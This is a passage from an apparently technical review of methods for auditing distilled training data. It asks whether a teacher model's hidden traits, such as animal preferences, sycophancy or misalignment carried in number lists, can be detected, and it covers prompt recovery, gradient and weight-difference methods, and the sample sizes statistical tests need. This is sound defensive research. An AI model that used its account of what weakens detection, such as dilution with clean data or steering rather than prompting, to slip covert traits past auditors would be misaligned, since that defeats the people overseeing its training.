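OPRO's failure is consistent with what Cloud and colleagues found when they asked models to read the lists. When the researchers tested OPRO on a teacher told to use only the digits 6 and 7, it found the rule in all five runs, so the failure is not simply due to a weak method. GPT-5.4-mini could describe a pattern visible in the numbers, but not a preference for cats.

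### How often would the search name a trait that isn't there?

A recovered prompt about owls is convincing only if SALVE rarely produces one from an ordinary file. The best evidence on number lists comes from the experiment, described earlier, that diluted the trait data with unrelated numbers. The recovered prompts began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer it, so whether the search names the right animal depends on the data. But the researchers counted only mentions of the correct animal, so the result does not show how often a file without a trait would yield a prompt about some other animal.

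In the clearest control, the researchers ran SALVE on a different kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some pairs were selected to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, and others were chosen at random. A language model then read each recovered prompt and guessed what training on the data would do. SALVE almost always produced generic prompts from the random pairs, and the guesses almost never matched either trait. One exception was a run that returned an empty prompt, for which the model guessed sycophancy in four out of ten attempts. Some of the apparent successes with sycophancy may therefore be partly due to sycophancy being an obvious guess.

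An auditor with a number file should run SALVE several times on control lists from the same model and count how often the prompts express any strong preference. The final comparison should use lists that were not part of the search. A search through hundreds of candidates will find some that fit chance patterns in its 256 lists, so the lowest loss on those lists will tend to be lower than the same prompt's loss on new ones.

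### Traits that are in the data but do not transfer

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B students picked up almost none of their teachers' animal preference under the usual training method, but SALVE still recovered prompts naming the animal from the teachers' lists. The preference did transfer in both models when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, or when they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The lists therefore carried the preference even though the usual training method failed to transfer it.

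In Amram's experiment, the base model could also tell the owl teacher's lists from the train teacher's, although students trained on the owl teacher's numbers named owls at most 2% of the time. Those students gave "owl" a somewhat higher probability than control students did, but the probability of "eagle" tripled, so the change was not specific to owls.

Training can also move a student away from its teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students trained on number lists from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. SALVE still identified dogs as a Qwen teacher's favourite animal from its lists in four runs out of five. Likelihood methods can therefore reveal how someone prompted the teacher, while trial students show how a particular kind of training on the lists would change a model.

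SALVE is much less reliable when the teacher's trait did not come from a prompt. With steered teachers, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the search evaluated such a prompt but chose a different one with a lower loss. These 36 were not search errors, because no system prompt had produced the data and the best-fitting prompt did not have to mention the animal.

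### Gradient auditing

For steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe's gradient method is a natural alternative. It asks how the model's internal activations would have to change to make the lists more probable. If v is the vector for an animal and ε a small number, adding εv to the activations h changes the log-probability of a list by approximately

ε ⟨v, ∇ₕ log P(y | x)⟩.

This is a likelihood ratio for a very slightly steered model, so lists from a cat-steered teacher should have an average gradient related to the cat vector. As described earlier, this held in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, while lists from prompted teachers showed nothing useful. Using the average gradient as a steering vector moderately shifted Gemma's preferences towards the animal but had no coherent effect on Llama. The method needs the original model's weights and a teacher that was steered rather than prompted.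 It also needs a vector for each suspected animal, because the words most strongly linked to the gradient did not include the animal's name.

Hadley and Gultepe had more success without a suspected trait when they trained a steering vector on the lists from scratch, leaving the model's weights fixed. For a Gemma teacher steered towards cats, the words the vector promoted most were all forms of "cat". For prompted teachers, the words were meaningless. An auditor who does not know how a teacher acquired its trait has reason to try both this method and SALVE, which works best on prompted teachers and does badly on steered ones.

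### Trial training with several datasets

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes STIFLE, a method that needs no suspected trait but does need several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in weights, Δⱼ. The method assumes that a trait alters the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills that the tasks teach vary from one dataset to another. If Δ̄ is the average change and S the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

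û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Suppose the changes have only two components, a trait and a skill, which vary independently. The trait has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and the skill has a mean of 5 and a variance of 10. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each mean by its variance gives 25 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

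The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 teachers with animal preferences, using ten tasks that included number lists, code, lists of colours and news summaries. They estimated the direction û from nine tasks and applied it to the student from the tenth. Removing the component along û eliminated the student's preference without harming its performance on the task. To find out what û represented, they subtracted several times that component. At roughly five to eight times, the student mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" It also named the animal when asked for its least favourite, so the method reveals the trait's subject but not whether the teacher liked or disliked it.

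STIFLE always returns a direction, whether or not the teacher had a trait, so the researchers describe it as a screening procedure. It also works only if the students acquire the trait, so it would miss the preferences that SALVE found in Llama's lists. It needs more than a single file of numbers, even if that file is split into ten parts, because all ten students would learn the same skill of continuing number lists and the method could not distinguish that skill from the trait.

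## How much data each kind of test needs

An auditor with the right model and both prompts can sometimes tell an owl prompt from a default one using only two of the 10,000 replies in a typical owl file. A test that had to detect any possible change in whole replies would need more replies than anyone could generate. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below assume a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% requires roughly 15% to 60% more data, depending on the test.

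### One number that becomes more common

Suppose a model without the trait writes 087 once in every 1,000 numbers. A control file of 100,000 numbers then contains it about 100 times. If A is the count in the suspect file and B the count in the control, the difference in standard errors is approximately

z = (A − B) / √(A + B).

An auditor with no reason to single out 087 has to compare all 1,000 numbers. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each comparison from 0.05 to 0.00005, or z = 4.06. Counts of 166 and 100 give z = 66/√266 = 4.05, so the rate has to rise about 1.66-fold for the expected difference to reach the threshold. Even then, the auditor would flag 087 only half the time, because the observed difference would fall below the threshold as often as above it. Reaching 80% power takes a 1.82-fold rise.

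Smaller rises quickly become expensive. If p is the ordinary rate and f the factor by which it rises, each file needs about

n = 24(f + 1) / (p(f − 1)²)

numbers, where 24 is (4.06 + 0.84)² and 0.84 is the margin that gives 80% power. For p = 0.1%, a doubling takes 72,000 numbers, a 1.5-fold rise takes 240,000, and a 1.1-fold rise takes 5 million.

The auditor can detect smaller rises without more suspect data. A control file ten times as large reduces chance variation on the control side and lowers the required rise from 1.66-fold to about 1.45-fold. Naming 087 in advance removes the need for the correction, and a 1.25-fold rise is then enough. If the auditor counts a known list of ten linked numbers together, each with an ordinary rate of 0.1%, a joint rise of 7.5% reaches the threshold.

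When only a few numbers change and nobody knows which, testing for the largest single deviation is sound. *Sparse Uniformity Testing* (2021) proves that such a test needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible test when the sample is much larger than k log k, where k is the number of categories. With 1,000 possible numbers, k log k is about 6,900, well below the 100,000 numbers in an owl file.

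### A small change in every number

The chi-square test suits the opposite case, a slight change in all the frequencies. Suppose the trait makes half of the 1,000 numbers 5% more common and the other half 5% less common. With n numbers in each file and a relative shift of δ, the change adds about nδ²/2 to the average value of χ². Without a change, χ² averages 999 and exceeds 1,074 only 5% of the time. To exceed 1,074 in 80% of files, it needs an average about 117 higher, so

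n = 2 × 117 / 0.05² ≈ 93,000

numbers per file. An owl file has just enough. If each frequency shifts by 1% instead, the requirement is 25 times as large, or 2.3 million numbers. A control so large that its frequencies are practically exact would halve both figures.

### Detecting any change at all

Both calculations assume a particular kind of change. Theorists have also worked out how much data a test needs if it must detect every change of a given size, whichever outcomes it affects. They usually measure the size by the total variation distance ε. For a known distribution over k possible outcomes, the number of observations is of the order of

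√k / ε².

In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) traces the key idea for testing uniformity to Liam Paninski, who showed in 2008 that counting repeated outcomes can reveal a departure from uniformity even when most outcomes never appear. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) credits Gregory and Paul Valiant with an optimal test for any known distribution, which needs a sample size of the same order.

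An auditor who has only a suspect file and a control file knows neither distribution exactly. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that each file then needs a number of observations of the order of

max(k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), √k / ε²).

The table applies both formulas to ε = 0.05, leaving out constant factors.

| Outcome | Possible values | Known distribution | Two unknown distributions |
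|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 10 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| One number from 000 to 999 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers | 10⁶ | 400,000 | 540,000 |
| A ten-number reply | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²¹ |

An owl file has 90,000 neighbouring pairs within its replies, which is too few even for a test on pairs. A larger control helps a little. According to a formula in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), a control of a million pairs would reduce the number of suspect pairs needed from 540,000 to 400,000.

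The missing constants could have made these figures misleading, but for a uniform distribution Kipnis supplies them. The test needs

nε₁² / √(2k) ≥ z₁₋α + z₁₋β,

where ε₁ is the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, or twice the total variation distance. The right-hand side is 1.64 + 0.84 for a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. At a total variation distance of 0.05, this gives 11,000 for single numbers and 3.5 × 10¹⁷ for whole replies, close to the figures in the table. The left-hand side also determines how quickly errors disappear. When the best test has a value of 2, its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 32%. Doubling the data raises the value to 4 and cuts the total to 4.6%.

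*Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) mentions a case that helps explain the square root. Suppose one source writes all 10³⁰ possible replies equally often, and another uses only a random half of them, also equally often. The total variation distance between them is 0.5, which is large. But an auditor who does not know which half the second source uses learns nothing from a reply that has not appeared before. The only evidence is that the second source's replies repeat twice as often, and repeats become common only after about 10¹⁵ replies. In a file of 10,000 replies, the expected number of repeats is around 10⁻²² for either source.

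Real models are much less varied than this. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Qwen2.5's lists had a loss of about 0.41 nats per token under the teacher's own prompt. At roughly 38 tokens per list, that is about 16 nats, the entropy of some 6 million equally likely lists. For a distribution that concentrated, the general bound falls to around a million replies, or perhaps more, because the exact formula gives rare replies more weight than the entropy does. But the replies would all have to answer the same request, and an owl file usually has one reply per request.

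The auditor can also reduce k by merging numbers into groups. Rearranging Kipnis's condition gives the largest number of groups that a sample can support:

k = n²ε₁⁴ / (2(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)²).

With 100,000 numbers and ε₁ = 0.02, the limit is about 130 groups, so the auditor would have to merge the 1,000 possible numbers into groups of about eight. Merging can hide a pattern, because increases and decreases within a group cancel. Kipnis illustrates this with a density that rises and falls by 20% in 50 regular waves. With 5,000 observations, a test can use up to 303 equal groups and keep its two error rates to a total of 10%. With exactly 50 groups, each group contains one complete wave, so the test can't detect the pattern.

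### Why a targeted test needs less

The general bounds apply to tests that must detect every change of a given size. An auditor who suspects one particular change needs far fewer replies. In the example with half of the possible replies, suppose the auditor knows which half the second source uses. Each reply from the first source has a 50% chance of falling inside that half, so seven in a row would all do so only once in 128 times. Seven replies are therefore enough for this test, while a test for every change of that size would need about 10¹⁵.

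Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study this kind of problem, in which both hypotheses specify every probability. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the number of observations needed for an error rate of δ is of the order of log(1/δ)/H², where

H² = 1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

is the Hellinger divergence. The number of possible outcomes does not appear in the formula. Because H² is always at least ε²/2, and the error rate is at most ½exp(−nH²), about 1,840 observations are enough to separate any two known distributions at a total variation distance of 0.05 with an average error of 5%. It makes no difference whether there are ten possible replies or 10³⁰.

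If the auditor knows which 500 of the 1,000 numbers became more common in the earlier example of a 5% shift, the test can use their combined share, which rises from 50% to 52.5%. Comparing that share between the two files takes about 5,000 numbers per file, instead of the 93,000 the chi-square test needs. The chi-square test's disadvantage grows with the square root of the number of categories, so it is modest for digits and very large for whole replies.

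### How fast a likelihood ratio grows

A model's own probabilities provide a targeted test for whole replies. In the SALVE experiments, the average loss per token was 0.410 nats under the teacher's real prompt and 0.516 nats under Qwen's default prompt.

The difference of 0.106 nats is the average log-likelihood ratio per token, so the total reaches 6.9 nats after about 65 tokens, or fewer than two lists. At 6.9 nats, the data are 1,000 times as probable under the real prompt as under the default prompt. If the probabilities are exact, control data reach that ratio at most once in 1,000 times. The number of tokens needed was similar for all four animals, from 62 for owls to 71 for dogs.

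Some of that evidence is unrelated to the animal, since the gibberish prompts described earlier also reduced the loss, to 0.452, perhaps by changing the format or style. If only the remaining 0.042 nats per token reflected the animal, the auditor would need about 165 tokens, or between four and five lists, to accumulate 6.9 nats. Liu and colleagues compared owl prompts with prompts about other animals, which removes most effects of format, and found an average gap of only 0.006 nats per token. At that rate the auditor would need 1,150 tokens, or about 30 lists.

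Amram's results for OLMo allow a rough check. If a log-likelihood ratio is accurate and roughly normal, the average evidence in one list is

[Φ⁻¹(AUC)]² nats,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Teachers compared | AUC for one list | Nats per list | Lists for 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls and no prompt | 0.97 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Owls and trains | 0.88 | 1.4 | 5 |
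| Owls and eagles | 0.82 | 0.8 | 8 |

The AUCs come from tests that use the generating model and its real prompts. Comparing the owl prompt with no prompt gives 3.5 nats, close to the 4 nats per list that SALVE's losses imply for Qwen. In both models, distinguishing one animal from another takes more data than detecting a system prompt.

An auditor who does not know the trait can test many candidate prompts with little extra data. To keep the same false-positive rate with M candidates, the threshold must rise by log M nats, which is 4.6 nats for a hundred animals and 13.8 for a million prompts. Even at the low rate of 0.006 nats per token, 13.8 nats take about 60 more lists. This helps explain how a search such as SALVE's can succeed with 10,000 lists when a test for every possible change would need 10¹⁷ or more. The calculation assumes that one of the million prompts is close to the real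 one.

### Adding up weak scores

The scores available to an auditor are often much weaker than these. Suppose each list gets a score, and the scores are independent and roughly normal with the same spread for trait and control lists. If the two averages differ by Δ and the standard deviation is σ, then

AUC₁ = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)).

Adding up k lists multiplies the difference by k but the standard deviation by only √k. The AUC for the total is therefore

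AUCₖ = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁)).

For example, Φ⁻¹(0.62) is 0.305. Multiplying by √30 gives 1.67, and Φ(1.67) is 0.95. The formula fits Amram's base-model results for number lists well:

| Teachers compared | 1 list | 10 lists, predicted | 10 lists, observed | 30 lists, predicted | 30 lists, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls and trains | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Owls and eagles | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
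| Owls and no prompt | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Van der Weijden and colleagues found an AUC of 0.53 for panda lists. If that reflects a real difference, the formula gives an AUC of 0.66 for 30 lists and 0.99 for 1,000. With a single-list AUC of 0.51, a test would need about 8,600 lists to reach 0.99, which an owl file can still provide.

Harmless differences also become easier to detect with more lists. A small mismatch in numerical precision might separate single lists with an AUC of 0.51, too small to notice, but over 10,000 lists the AUC would be 0.99. If a trait and a difference in temperature each move the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, their effects stay equal however many lists the auditor adds. More lists make the auditor more certain that the files differ, but not that the trait is the reason.

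Amram checked for this problem by scoring teachers with headers unrelated to their prompts. On written answers, headers about animals should not have separated a teacher with a secret wish to harm the user from one with a secret wish for friendship. With 30 answers, however, these headers gave AUCs of 0.31 to 0.33, consistently ranking the teachers in the wrong direction. By the pooling formula, a single-answer AUC of about 0.47 is enough to produce this result.

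A constant bias in the score also adds up across lists. In Amram's fit for owls against no prompt, the total for 30 number lists had to exceed about 16 nats before the fit favoured the owl teacher. The base model's score was therefore biased towards owls by about half a nat per list. An auditor who took any positive total as evidence of owls would be wrong more often as the number of lists grew.

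Finally, pooling magnifies chance patterns in the reference data. In Amram's test with shuffled labels, the middle 90% of AUCs spanned only about 0.04 for single answers, compared with 0.3 for sums of 30. An auditor with 10,000 suspect lists and 1,000 control lists has the same problem and can fix it by generating more control lists.

### When the observations are not independent

All of these calculations count independent observations, and the numbers in one reply are not independent. If m numbers share a reply and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of a count or an average grows by a factor of

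1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For ten-number replies with ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so 100,000 numbers provide as much information as about 69,000 independent ones. In the earlier example of five random numbers, each written twice, the average correlation is 1/9 and the factor is 2. If a model avoids repeats, the correlation is slightly negative. For a number that appears 0.1% of the time, this lowers the variance by less than 1%, which an auditor can ignore.

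The same formula applies to the lists in a file, with more serious consequences. Two clean files may come from prompts with different wording, or from slightly different software, and such a difference shifts all the scores in a file together. If ρ is now the correlation between scores from the same file, the pooled AUC becomes

AUCₖ = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁) / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.01, combining 1,000 lists raises a single-list AUC of 0.53 to only 0.76 instead of 0.99, and no number of lists can raise it above 0.77. To do better, the auditor has to measure how much clean files vary, for instance with controls from many different prompts, and find a score that varies less from one clean file to another.

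### Dilution with clean data

If only a share s of the lists in a file carries the trait, the average score shifts by s times as much as it would if they all did, and the test needs about 1/s² times as many lists. With a score that separates trait lists from clean ones with an AUC of 0.62, and a control large enough to fix the clean average precisely, the test needs about 33 lists if all of them carry the trait, 3,300 if one in ten does, and 13,300 if one in twenty does. In a file of 10,000 lists, this test has 80% power only when at least 6% of them carry the trait.

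Tests on counts also need more data when some of the lists are clean. If the trait doubles the frequency of 087, a test needs 72,000 numbers when every list carries the trait. If half of the lists are clean, 087 is only 1.5 times as frequent as usual, and the test needs 240,000 numbers. If only a tenth of the lists carry the trait, 087 is 1.1 times as frequent as usual, and the test needs 5 million. The chi-square test for a 5% shift in every number needs 93,000 numbers when every list carries the trait and 370,000 when half of them are clean.

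Adding clean lists to a trait file weakens the signal less than replacing trait lists with them. Adding 90,000 clean lists to 10,000 trait lists leaves the total shift in the scores unchanged but multiplies its standard deviation by about √10, so the signal is about a third as strong relative to the noise. Replacing 9,000 of the 10,000 trait lists with clean ones would make the signal a tenth as strong.

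When single lists give strong evidence, adding up all the scores is not the best way to find a diluted trait. If a known share s of the lists carries it and Λᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of list i, the Neyman–Pearson statistic for the mixture is

Σᵢ log(1 − s + s·exp(Λᵢ)).

This gives clearly suspicious lists much more weight than ordinary ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lists come from an owl teacher and the scores have an AUC of 0.97, as in the comparison with no prompt. If the scores are accurate and normally distributed, those 100 lists would raise the plain total by 2.7 standard deviations. But about 11 lists would score above 6.9 nats, compared with an average of 0.4 lists in a clean file, and the auditor could examine them separately. With the base model's much weaker scores, hardly any single list would stand out, and this approach would gain little.

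### Rare traits among many files

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 files, and ten of them carry the trait. A test with 80% power finds eight of the ten. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean files, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. At a rate of 1%, it flags about 100 clean files, and 7% of the flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be 0.08%.

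If one file in 1,000 has a trait, the log-odds that a given file has it are about −6.9 nats before any test. A log-likelihood ratio of 6.9 nats raises the probability to only one half, and another 6.9 nats raise the odds to 1,000 to 1.

Much stricter thresholds require only moderately more data. For the score with an AUC of 0.62, lowering the permitted error rate from 5% to 0.08% raises the requirement from 33 lists per file to 86. For omnibus tests, a bound in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) implies that lowering the rate from 5% to 0.001% roughly doubles the data needed to compare two files of three-digit numbers.

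The amount of data needed to detect a rare trait can also depend on how the trait changes a model's output. The following figures illustrate an abstract example from Pensia and colleagues. Suppose models with the trait write a certain number once in 1,000 times, and clean models never write it. A single appearance proves that the trait is present, so with about 2,300 numbers per file the auditor can catch 90% of trait files, however rare the trait is. Now suppose instead that clean models write the number once in 1,000 times and models with the trait never do. A short clean file may lack the number by chance and be mistaken for a trait file, and clean files are far more common. To reach the same overall error rate as before, the auditor needs about 9,200 numbers per file if one file in 1,000 has the trait, and about 16,100 if one in a million does.

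These calculations assume that clean files trigger the test only by chance. Suppose 1% of the clean files differ from their controls for a harmless reason, such as a different temperature. With enough numbers per file, the test will flag all 100 of them at any threshold. Even if it also flagged all ten trait files, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The auditor can raise that share only by using controls that reproduce the harmless differences, because larger files would make those differences easier to detect too.
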